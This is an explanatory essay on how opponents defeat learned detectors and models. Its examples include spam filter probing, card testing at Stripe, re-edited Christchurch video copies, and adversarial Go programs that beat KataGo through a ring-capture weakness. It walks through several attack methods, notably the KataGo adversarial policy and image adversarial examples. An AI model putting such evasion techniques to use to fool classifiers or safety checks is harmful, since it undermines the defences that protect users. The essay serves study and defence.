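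In repeated rounds where the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spam was full of certain harmless words, the filter stopped treating them as harmless. The spammer then dropped them, so they soon looked harmless again and he went back to using them. A filter that kept data from earlier rounds could presumably have broken this cycle.

### Learning about a filter from outside

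Real spammers can't read a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who learns by sending test messages to his own account and seeing which ones arrive. He needs only one message that passes and is still close to his preferred sales pitch, which is much easier than reconstructing the filter. For a common type of filter, it can be computationally intractable to find out whether a given word matters. Yet they proved that he can find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of tests that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

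Lowd and Meek then simulated such a spammer against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half the time, he came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes. But he typically needed between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and his word list. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, he never found a starting point. They had not tried to keep the number of tests low, and they expected that an experienced spammer could succeed with far fewer.

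A mail company can therefore defend itself by making a spammer's tests of its filter slow, expensive or easy to notice, even if the filter becomes no more accurate. It can also retrain the filter often, though Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns about a filter today will still help him tomorrow.

### How quickly does a detector go out of date?

Researchers can also study how long a detector stays useful by testing it on cases in the order they appeared. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues did this for malware in *TESSERACT* (2019), using 129,000 Android apps spanning more than three years. Published malware detectors had achieved nearly perfect scores, but many of the tests mixed old and new apps, so a detector could train on apps newer than the ones it was tested on. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested three detectors only on apps newer than those used for training, the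 scores were lower and tended to fall over time.

They also corrected for test collections with an unrealistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its alarms are right 95% of the time when half the apps in a test are malicious, but only 67% of the time when a tenth are.

The decay over time doesn't prove that malware writers were reacting to the detectors. A detector would go out of date even if no criminal had ever tested an app against it, because honest developers change their apps whenever Android changes and criminals adopt new tools for reasons unrelated to detection. Time-ordered tests measure how much performance drops, but not how much of the drop comes from malware writers trying to evade detection.

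### Card testing

Thieves who buy a list of stolen card numbers don't know which cards still work. To find out, they write programs that try a tiny payment with each card, or try to save it to an account on a shop's website. This is called card testing. The thieves then sell the working cards. Shops pay a network fee for every attempt, and more if the cardholder disputes the charge. According to Stripe, an American payments company, card testing can bankrupt a small shop within hours. At the peak of a wave of attacks in 2022, Stripe was blocking more than 20 million attempts a day.

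Card testers are hard to spot at large retailers because their few hundred payments of 30 or 50 cents are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of genuine ones. In 2025, Stripe introduced what it calls a payments foundation model, a neural network trained on tens of billions of payments. The model turns each payment into a list of numbers that also reflects activity on the same card, device or shop in the last few minutes. Similar payments get similar numbers, so two hundred nearly identical requests that arrive about 40 seconds apart form a visible cluster, even if each looks legitimate by itself.

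Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, says in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, that the detection rate for card testing at large merchants rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement gives only a relative increase of 64%, which matches her figures (97 / 59 = 1.64). By her figures, the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%, a factor of nearly 14.

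This result is impressive, but Stripe gave no false alarm rate with it, and a detector that blocked every small payment would catch 100% of card testing. Stripe says in *Optimizing payments at scale* that its fraud tools as a whole block fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, but it gives no separate figure for card testing. The increase also applies only to large merchants. The Stack, a technology news site, read Stripe's more detailed numbers as showing big gains for big customers and roughly unchanged performance otherwise.

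It is also unclear what the 97% is a percentage of. Card networks don't label card testing, so nobody has a complete list of attacks. Sands says Stripe first used the new model internally to find likely attacks, had experts check them, and trained its older model on the results. If the list of known attacks comes partly from the new model, it may omit attacks the model misses. If the model caught 970 of 1,000 known attacks but missed another 200 that nobody had noticed, its true detection rate would be 81%. The older model also did much better once it was trained on the new labels, so part of the improvement came from better data, not from using a more complex model at the moment of payment.

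When a system faces an opponent, the date of the measurement matters most. Stripe says the rate went up "practically overnight", so thieves had designed those attacks to get past the old models. The 97% therefore measures how well the new model did before anyone had a chance to respond to it.

### Did the fraudsters adapt?

There is some evidence that they did. Merchant Risk Council's *Using AI to Combat Rising Card Testing* (2025), a summary of a talk that Sony and Stripe gave in September 2025, mentions that Stripe was seeing more sophisticated, AI-driven and distributed attacks. Thieves trying not to form a cluster would probably spread their attacks out, though they had other reasons to do so as well. Stripe doesn't appear to have published a later detection rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain has lasted.

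In the same interview, Sands says that e-commerce fraud across the industry had risen by about 15% in a year, while the rate of disputed payments at Stripe's customers had fallen by 17%. She attributes this to Stripe adapting faster than the fraudsters. It would also fit with fraudsters moving to shops with weaker protection, in which case some of the fraud that Stripe's customers avoided happened at other companies instead. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since one counts fraud and the other counts disputes.

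By 2026, fraudsters had also begun exploiting free trials of AI services. AI companies pay for the computing power behind every answer, so a free trial is worth money to anyone who can resell it. Bakouch reports in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network are linked to people opening multiple accounts. One user had opened more than 86,000 accounts, according to Stripe's conference talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud*. Stripe's staff used to look for gibberish email addresses and inconsistent names, but fraudsters now use AI to generate convincing ones.

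In the same talk, Jacob Witt describes several rounds of this contest at Cursor, the coding tool, where he is a product manager. Cursor offered free trials without asking for a payment card, until the trials used about as much computing power as some groups of paying customers. It then began to require a card, and later ended the trials. Cursor also didn't charge for requests that ended in an error, and it counted a cancelled request as an error. Some users waited until the AI had written nearly all of the code, then cancelled and kept the code for free. Others published instructions for doing this. When Cursor stopped it, so many accounts protested on its forum that the company nearly gave in, before concluding that many of them were bots.

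The weakness was in a rule, as in the British bank fraud, and every repair took something away from honest customers.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook's software didn't recognise the video as an attack. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, explained that such software needs many thousands of examples, and that events like this are rare (Rosen, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, 2019). The software also has to tell real shootings from live-streamed video games. Rosen's account doesn't suggest that the killer filmed in a way meant to fool the software, so this failure belongs to the natural long tail.

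After that, Facebook mostly had to deal with copies. It made a digital fingerprint of the video to block visually similar uploads. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared. About one in five of the copies it found had therefore got past the first check, and the count excludes copies it never found.

Rosen describes two groups of people who made the altered copies. A core group kept editing the video specifically to defeat Facebook's detection. A much broader group unintentionally made the video harder to match by filming a television or computer screen with a phone, recording their own screens or re-cutting the video for a website. By the dependence test, the core group's copies are adversarial novelty and most of the others belong to the natural long tail, because a person filming a television would have done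 the same whatever software Facebook used. Both kinds of copy reached the same system on the same day, and its operators couldn't always have told them apart.

One of Facebook's responses, comparing soundtracks, worked on both. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the company began doing this because people who had changed the picture beyond recognition had often left the sound alone. Members of the core group could have altered the sound too, but each further change would have made the video less like the one they wanted people to see.

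Facebook found just over 800 visually distinct versions among about 1.5 million copies, an average of nearly 1,900 copies of each. The copies were surely spread very unevenly across these versions, but most uploads must have been repeats of a version that Facebook's staff could already have fingerprinted.

Coded language works under a similar constraint, because it is useful only if its audience understands it. TikTok users who think the platform suppresses videos about killing or suicide write "unalive" instead. The new word gets past a list of banned terms, but once enough viewers understand it, so do the moderators. The moderators may still decide not to block it, because many people who use it are discussing suicide for good reasons.

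### Music that nobody listens to

The French streaming service Deezer began detecting AI-generated songs in January 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 of them a day. By June 2026 it was receiving almost 90,000 a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. By October, Deezer had found more than 42 million such tracks and kept them out of its recommendations, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

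Hardly anyone listens to AI-generated songs. Deezer removed them from its playlists to find out how many people would seek them out anyway, and found that about 70% of the remaining plays were fraudulent (Michigan Public, 2025). Fraudsters usually have software play the songs to collect royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that Deezer put the fraudulent share for all of 2025 at up to 85%, compared with 8% for its entire catalogue.

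AI-generated songs account for 1% to 3% of all plays on Deezer, and up to 85% of those plays are fraudulent. Fraudulent plays of AI-generated songs therefore make up at most about 2.6% of all plays (0.85 × 3%), roughly a third of the 8% that are fraudulent overall. Most fraudulent plays on Deezer are therefore of music that its detector doesn't classify as AI-generated.

Deezer has to detect both AI-generated music and fake listeners. Its music detector recognises the output of popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer's engineers can add others if they have examples (Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). When a company releases a new generator, the detector has to classify unfamiliar songs, but the company would have released the generator even if Deezer had no detector. The people who run the fake listeners, however, have a strong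 reason to study how Deezer spots them. Having thousands of songs probably helps them avoid detection, since 100 plays each of 10,000 songs attract less attention than a million plays of one.

### When does an attack pay?

Suppose a spammer spends $200 on finding a wording that passes, and each message delivered earns him a twentieth of a cent on average. If *n* messages get through before the mail company blocks the wording, his profit is

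$0.0005*n* − $200

He breaks even at 400,000 messages. If the company takes a million messages to notice, he makes $300 and starts looking for the next wording. If it takes 100,000, he loses $150 and may give up. The company can make him stop without foreseeing every wording, by making new wordings more expensive to find, blocking successful ones sooner, or reducing what each success is worth.

Updating models quickly has been one of the most useful defences. During the 2022 wave, Stripe cut the time it took to launch an updated model from a day or two to under an hour. If thieves attack at a steady rate and only an update stops them, each trick now earns them at most about a twenty-fourth as much as before. Stripe also capped the number of requests it would process in a short time, which blocked nearly 40 million card tests that year without having to recognise a new pattern.

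Much of what opponents send is repetitive because they need to recover the cost of a search. A quarter of the card-testing attacks that Stripe blocks involve more than a million attempts on a single business (Stripe's *The 2025 state of AI and fraud report*, 2025). Repetition gives a learned model plenty of examples, and it can also make a thief lose what he has already gained. If he uses a stolen card successfully and then tries it elsewhere, the second attempt may reveal that the first was fraudulent, and Stripe can reverse the earlier payment.

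A card tester could avoid forming a cluster by spacing out his attempts and imitating ordinary shoppers, but he would then test fewer cards a day while the banks went on cancelling the rest of his list. Stripe's model can therefore remain useful after thieves learn about it. This counts against reading the stable-world principle as a rule that complex models fail wherever there is an opponent. Card testing is unstable in the sense that thieves change their behaviour in response to the model, yet a complex model with a great deal of data made a large difference there, though a simpler one might have done as well.

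A contest like this can become stable while some fraud continues. Dalvi and colleagues proved that in a simple version of their game, where each possible change to a message either reduces the spammer's gain by one unit or is impossible, there is always a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Real opponents don't have the information to calculate that pair, but they may get close by trial and error, with the spammer sending whatever is still profitable and the mail company tolerating what would cost too much to block.

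An attack that wasn't worth the trouble a few years ago may be profitable now because it has become easier to carry out, even if the defence hasn't weakened. Making a convincing fake identity used to take specialist knowledge and criminal contacts, but Krauss (2026), in *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*, reports that this barrier has largely gone. A fraud manager at the tax company H&R Block needed one photograph, 30 seconds of audio and about 20 minutes to produce a video of himself speaking fluent Mandarin, Italian and Russian.

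A single defender may also be unable to make an attack unprofitable. Deezer pays no royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent, and says fraud is the main motive behind most AI-generated uploads (Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*). Yet daily uploads of such songs rose about ninefold in a year and a half. Generating a song costs next to nothing, and the same song can earn money on other services, so uploaders have little reason to skip Deezer.

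The calculation also fails for people who aren't motivated by money. Those who kept re-editing the Christchurch video earned nothing from most of their uploads but continued anyway. A payments company can absorb the losses from the 3% of card-testing attacks it misses, but a single copy of a massacre video that stays online may be all the uploader wanted.

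## Does skill on ordinary cases protect against opponents?

The spam filters and fraud detectors in these contests made many mistakes even on ordinary cases. A much better model might leave an opponent no mistakes to exploit. The board game Go is a good test of this because its rules never change, Gigerenzer treats it as a model of a stable world, and the best programs have long been stronger than any human player.

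### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations before each move. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. They started with a randomly initialized network and had it play early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then the latest one with more and more search. The attacker learned from these games, while each version of KataGo stayed fixed. The attacker could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but had no access to its weights.

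A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacking program won 99.9% of its games against the latest version of KataGo, which played without search, by getting it to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

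They repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker with a different plan, this time using just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| Continuations KataGo explores per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it explores 4,096 continuations. Exploring ten million, about 2,400 times as many, raised its share of wins against the adversary from 3% to only 28%. That much search takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

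The attacking program loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by steering it into one particular kind of mistake. An attacker trained against the latest KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. An attacker trained against that early version did badly against the later ones. By the dependence test, these attacks are adversarial novelty.

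People can use the same plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, free moves at the start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. That game was mostly a quiet contest over territory. Shin and Pelrine faced different versions of KataGo, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing well, while someone who knew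 the program's weakness could beat it even after giving it nine.

### Stones in a loop

A group of connected stones is captured and removed from the board when the opponent fills its last liberty, which is an empty point next to the group. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

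KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks the network miscounts the ring's liberties. The network was convolutional, so each layer mostly passed information between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network could simply count liberties by passing a running total along the group. If a stone has one liberty of its own and there are three more to its east, the total passed west is four. This method gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round, so the network would count the same liberties two or three times and judge the group safer than it is.

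Wu supports this with edited positions. If he breaks the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappears. He is more than 70% confident that the general idea is right. A more complex counting method would handle rings correctly, but he estimates that large rings in danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so learning it would hardly have improved KataGo's results in training.

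Large rings were therefore part of Go's natural long tail before anyone attacked KataGo. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their program found it.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions with rings, at first 0.08% of all games. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win any of 50 games against a KataGo that explored only 32 continuations per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, for about half as long as before, and it won 47% of its games against a repaired KataGo exploring 4,096 continuations.

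Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, looked for a repair that would last. They expected Go to be an unusually easy case. The programs are far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and people can explain to a novice how to avoid the trap. They tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attack | Continuations per move | Attacker's win rate |
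|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
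| A different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. Training this attacker took 6% of the compute used to train the version of KataGo it beat.

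In each of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, then trained KataGo to beat it. With a modest amount of search, the retrained KataGo nearly always beat every attacker it had already met. New attackers still won by changing details such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find the trap no harder to avoid.

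The rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. The separate attacker, which used less than 5% as much compute as the repaired KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo explored 512 continuations but only 4% when it explored 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round remained effective against much more search, but it had used 26% as much compute as KataGo.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. If the ring problem came only from passing totals between neighbours, the change should have solved it. Their program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against a vision transformer.

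Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network. The original attacker played 720 games from positions that already contained a ring, winning 70% of them against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. This matters because, in Tseng and colleagues' results, KataGo's repaired versions also looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against them.

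Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that only plays itself may never explore certain positions. Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play can't be the whole cause, since both of their networks had learned from a million games between strong human players. The vulnerable programs had all seen very few large rings in danger, so the more general half of Wu's explanation, the lack of examples, holds up better than the half about convolution.

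In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the positions that used to cause it problems correctly, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. The positions vary in how many groups are racing to capture one another (two, three or four), how many liberties each group has, how many of those are shared, and which groups, if any, form a ring, so there are too many combinations to add examples of them all by hand. A person often understands the idea after a few examples, but the network needs examples of most of the combinations.

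KataGo has since adopted transformers too. The announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published an attack trained against the new networks, so it isn't clear whether they resist attacks any better.

The same problem occurs in the fighting game Street Fighter as in Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers froze a trained player and then trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter eventually won more than half its matches against players from every competitive training method they tried, and more than 90% against players from one of those methods.

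### Is a rare fault a serious one?

Someone who uses KataGo to review games could reasonably consider this weakness unimportant. If large rings in danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, fixing the fault can change the result of at most one ordinary game in 1,000. KataGo is still an excellent player, and an opponent who plays normally will almost never benefit from the weakness.

On the forum where Wu explained the fault, readers argued about whether the attack counts against KataGo's skill. One compared it to using a computer to prepare for a chess match, and said that a challenger who memorises the computer's refutation of an opening the world's best player likes has still won fairly. The same reader didn't expect a top human player to have a flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, as the attacking program does with KataGo.

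We can't learn much about a program's rare faults from its general skill, or the reverse. KataGo lost 97% of its games against an opponent who knew how to produce a fault that could affect at most 0.1% of ordinary games. A user who wants good analysis can ignore this fault, but a bank's customers couldn't if the bank used a similar program to approve payments.

The fault is only partly patchable. KataGo's developers can quickly train it to beat any attack they know about. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as repairing KataGo, so a developer who kept changing the program could make attacks difficult, much as payment companies do. But each repair covered only the variations it included and some similar ones. KataGo is also free to download, so an opponent can search for the next weakness in private, whereas a spammer has to send suspicious test messages.

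Go is stable in that its rules are fixed, but its cases aren't independent. Self-play doesn't make up for this, because the opponent it provides has the same blind spots as the program itself. In self-play, KataGo was unlikely to play a trap that its own network judged to be a losing plan.

### Noise and the nearest mistake

Researchers had already argued about the same question in image recognition. In the 2010s they found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph's pixels could make a program mistake a panda for a gibbon. They called such pictures adversarial examples. The main studies of how these relate to ordinary errors date from 2019 to 2022 and tested models much weaker than today's.

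Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors under random noise have the same cause. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose noise changes each number by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If we measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the noise moves the picture by about

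σ√150,528 ≈ 388σ

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near the picture. Then only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of just σ. If 1% of noisy pictures end up on the wrong side, the boundary must be 2.33σ away, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. An opponent who moves the picture straight towards the boundary therefore needs a change only 1/167 as large as the total noise.

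The same calculation shows why ordinary accuracy protects so little against opponents. If engineers cut the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million, the boundary moves from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Random errors become 10,000 times rarer, but an opponent only has to change the picture about twice as much. Ford and colleagues use a theorem about normal distributions to show that, whatever the shape of the region of errors, at least half of the noisy pictures lie as close to a mistake as they would with a flat boundary.

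Their experiments were consistent with this. Training a model on adversarial examples also made it better at handling random noise, and training it on noise made adversarial examples somewhat harder to find. But both kinds of training made the model worse at recognising pictures with added fog or reduced contrast.

### New photographs and old backgrounds

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether resistance to artificial changes, such as fog added by a computer, carries over to new photographs, including video frames and objects seen from odd angles. The study compared 204 models under 213 test conditions.

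A generally better model will usually do better on new photographs too, so they separated this from any extra benefit. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the standard test, *b* its accuracy on new photographs, and β(*a*) the accuracy on new photographs that is typical of ordinarily trained models with the same *a*. Then

effective robustness = *b* − β(*a*)

For example, if ordinary models that score 76% on the standard test typically score 64% on new photographs, a specially trained model with the same two scores has gained nothing from its special training. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to withstand noise or adversarial changes rarely did better on new photographs than their standard accuracy predicted. Training on much larger and more varied image collections sometimes helped.

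Training against an opponent can make a model worse at handling natural changes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that models trained on adversarial examples relied more on a picture's background than ordinary models did.

Suppose a model tells waterbirds from land birds by using the bird's shape *x*<sub>1</sub> and the background *x*<sub>2</sub>. In the training pictures, every waterbird is in front of water and every land bird is in front of land, so both features equal +1 for waterbirds and −1 for land birds. The model computes a score *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. An opponent who can move the pair (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) by a distance ε can change the score by up to ε√(*w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>²).

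| Weights on shape and background | Score for a waterbird on water | Most an opponent can change it | Score for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | ε | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | 1 | 0.71ε | 0 |

A model that uses the background as well as the object is harder to fool with small changes, because an opponent has to alter both. But it does no better than chance when an object appears against an unusual background, such as a duck on a lawn.

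All three findings can hold because they concern different changes. Random noise and adversarial changes both alter many pixels slightly, so moving the model's decision boundary away from a picture helps with both. A new background or viewing angle changes the picture far more, and in ways that small pixel changes don't reproduce. Training a model to resist small changes doesn't necessarily help with these larger ones, and it hurts if the model becomes resistant by relying on clues that hold only in the training pictures. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without saying which changes it can withstand.

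### Photographs that models get wrong

Models can also fail on photographs that nobody has altered. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) collected ordinary photographs and kept those that a widely used model got wrong. Another model of the time, not used in the selection, classified only about 2% of them correctly.

This collection mixes the two kinds of unfamiliar case. The photographers took their pictures without regard to the model, so each picture by itself belongs to the natural long tail. The researchers then selected the ones the model got wrong, so the mix depends on the model. A score of 2% on such a collection shows that different models share many of their mistakes, as different Go programs do. It doesn't mean that a model will fail on 98% of the odd photographs it meets by chance.

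Later models correctly identified most of this collection. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, got 77% of the photographs right, while an older model with the same accuracy on the standard test got 3% (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP's more varied training had covered much of the tail. Yet OpenAI researchers soon found that they could make CLIP identify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on it. CLIP had learned to read from its captioned pictures, which helps it with ordinary photographs but also gave opponents a new way to fool it.

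Small pixel changes also remain a problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning models, describes a cycle in which researchers build a defence against particular attacks, others break it with a different attack, and someone proposes the next defence. KataGo went through much the same cycle, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to board games.

### Using an opponent to find accidents

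An opponent can also help engineers who are worried only about failures that happen by chance, because it can expose rare mistakes that they might otherwise wait a long time to see. The attack on KataGo uncovered a mistake that could have decided a professional game every few years, and KataGo now judges most such positions correctly.

Developers of driverless cars use the same idea in simulation. A search program controls the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and looks for situations in which the driverless car crashes. The cases it finds depend on the driving software, so they are adversarial novelty by the dependence test. But the developers use them to learn about accidents that could happen without any opponent.

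A search aimed only at causing crashes will produce useless ones. For example, a lorry may swerve across three lanes to ram the car, which hardly ever happens and which no driver could avoid. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. They trained a model of real traffic and made the search stay close to behaviour that was likely under that model. They then checked whether the car could have avoided each crash by driving differently, and kept the cases where it could.

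Finding a crash doesn't tell an engineer how common it is, but she can correct for the search. Let *p* be the probability of a situation in real traffic and *q* its probability in the simulation. She counts each crash as *p*/*q* of a crash instead of one. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one encounter in a million, and the software hits the child half the time. With random testing, she would need about 20 million simulated encounters to see ten crashes. If the search produces the situation in one encounter in ten, she needs only 200. Each crash then counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so her estimate of the crash rate is

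10 × 0.00001 / 200 = 0.00000005 × 10 = 0.0000005

or one in two million encounters, which is correct. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to challenge a car in this way and cut the amount of testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*. If children run out ten times as often as the traffic model implies, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. If the simulator can't produce a situation, searching won't find it. Waymo could not have learned about flooded roads from a simulator without standing water, and a simulator with only neatly spaced cones might have missed the gaps that its cars drove through.

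A simulated opponent therefore helps most with rare combinations of familiar things, such as a van, a child and a wet road, because the simulator already contains the parts and there are data on how often each occurs. It also has to keep searching for different failures after it finds one. Most of Tseng and colleagues' attackers settled on some form of ring because a ring was enough to win. Similarly, a driving search that finds one way to cause a crash may keep producing versions of it and miss other dangers.

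Engineers can then add the crashes they found to the training data, but they should mix them with plenty of ordinary driving. Otherwise the car may learn to expect a child behind every van and brake so often that the drivers behind run into it. To check whether the repair worked, they need to run a new search against the retrained software, since replaying the old crashes would only show whether the car can handle those. They also need to test it on recorded traffic that no search has selected, which is closer to what the car will meet on the road.

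## Do simple rules hold up better than complex models?

One of the quickest repairs to KataGo was a simple rule that stopped it from passing too early. The rule completely defeated the first attacker but not the next, which exploited a weakness in the network itself. Gigerenzer recommends simple rules for an unstable world, but the world can be hard to predict because it has many rare cases, because it changes, or because someone is working against the model.

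"Simple" also has two meanings, as Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper, *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* A model may have few parts, such as input variables or assumed causes, or it may be inflexible, able to fit only a few patterns. A spam filter that adds up scores for 1,000 words has many parts but little flexibility, while a suitable formula with one adjustable number can fit almost any curve.

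### Rare cases in a stable world

If frequencies are fixed, more data help most with rare cases that share parts with common ones. Suppose the 500,000 kinds of odd situation in the earlier example are all the combinations of 100 obstacles, 50 road layouts, 20 kinds of weather and 5 kinds of light. After a million encounters, about 50,000 of them odd, a car hasn't met most combinations, but it has met each obstacle about 500 times and each layout about 1,000 times. If each part affected the right response separately, a model would need to learn only 175 numbers, one per part, and could handle combinations it had never met.

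Parts also interact. A stop sign, for example, means something different on a T-shirt. There are 8,850 possible pairs of parts, and the car has encountered even the rarest about ten times each, so a model flexible enough to learn how pairs interact can do better than one that isn't. The car has encountered most trios of obstacle, layout and weather at most once, so learning about every trio would take more data. Extra capacity becomes useful as data accumulate, as the stable-world principle implies.

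Extra capacity may also do less harm than the bias and variance account suggests. Dubova and colleagues show polynomials of different degrees fitted to noisy data from a polynomial of degree 3. The fit of degree 3 predicts well, the fit of degree 20 predicts badly, and the fit of degree 1,000 predicts well again, an effect called double descent. Countless polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through every data point, and the usual fitting methods seem to select smooth ones. Double descent weakens the case for choosing a small model just because data are scarce, but it is still unclear how well very large models do in entirely new settings.

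A short rule can cover cases that no data contain. Take "if unsure, stop". Let *p* be the chance that driving on causes a crash, *K* the cost of a crash and *s* the cost of stopping. The car should stop when

*pK* > *s*

If a crash is 100,000 times as bad as a stop, the car should stop whenever *p* is above one in 100,000. Nobody has to list the hazards, because the car responds to all of them by stopping. The rule would probably have kept the robotaxi out of the flood in April, since the car had detected water that might be too deep.

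But the rule needs a good estimate of *p*, which usually has to come from a complex model. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so a rule triggered by uncertainty would have acted too late. The rule also wouldn't help a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one. And stopping has to be safer than driving on, which is doubtful in the fast lane of a freeway.

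Gigerenzer's claim about complex algorithms mostly holds for a stationary long tail, where they should do best on average if they have enough data. A simple rule is more useful as a backup to a complex model than as a replacement for it.

### Bank loans and the illusion of progress

The best-known case for simple models in a changing world is the statistician David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). Hand argued that sophisticated methods get their advantage over simple ones from fine details in the data, and that these details often don't last.

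His argument starts with diminishing returns. Suppose every input has a correlation of τ with the outcome and ρ with every other input. His formula implies that *d* inputs together explain this share of the variation in the outcome:

*d*τ² / (1 + (*d* − 1)ρ)

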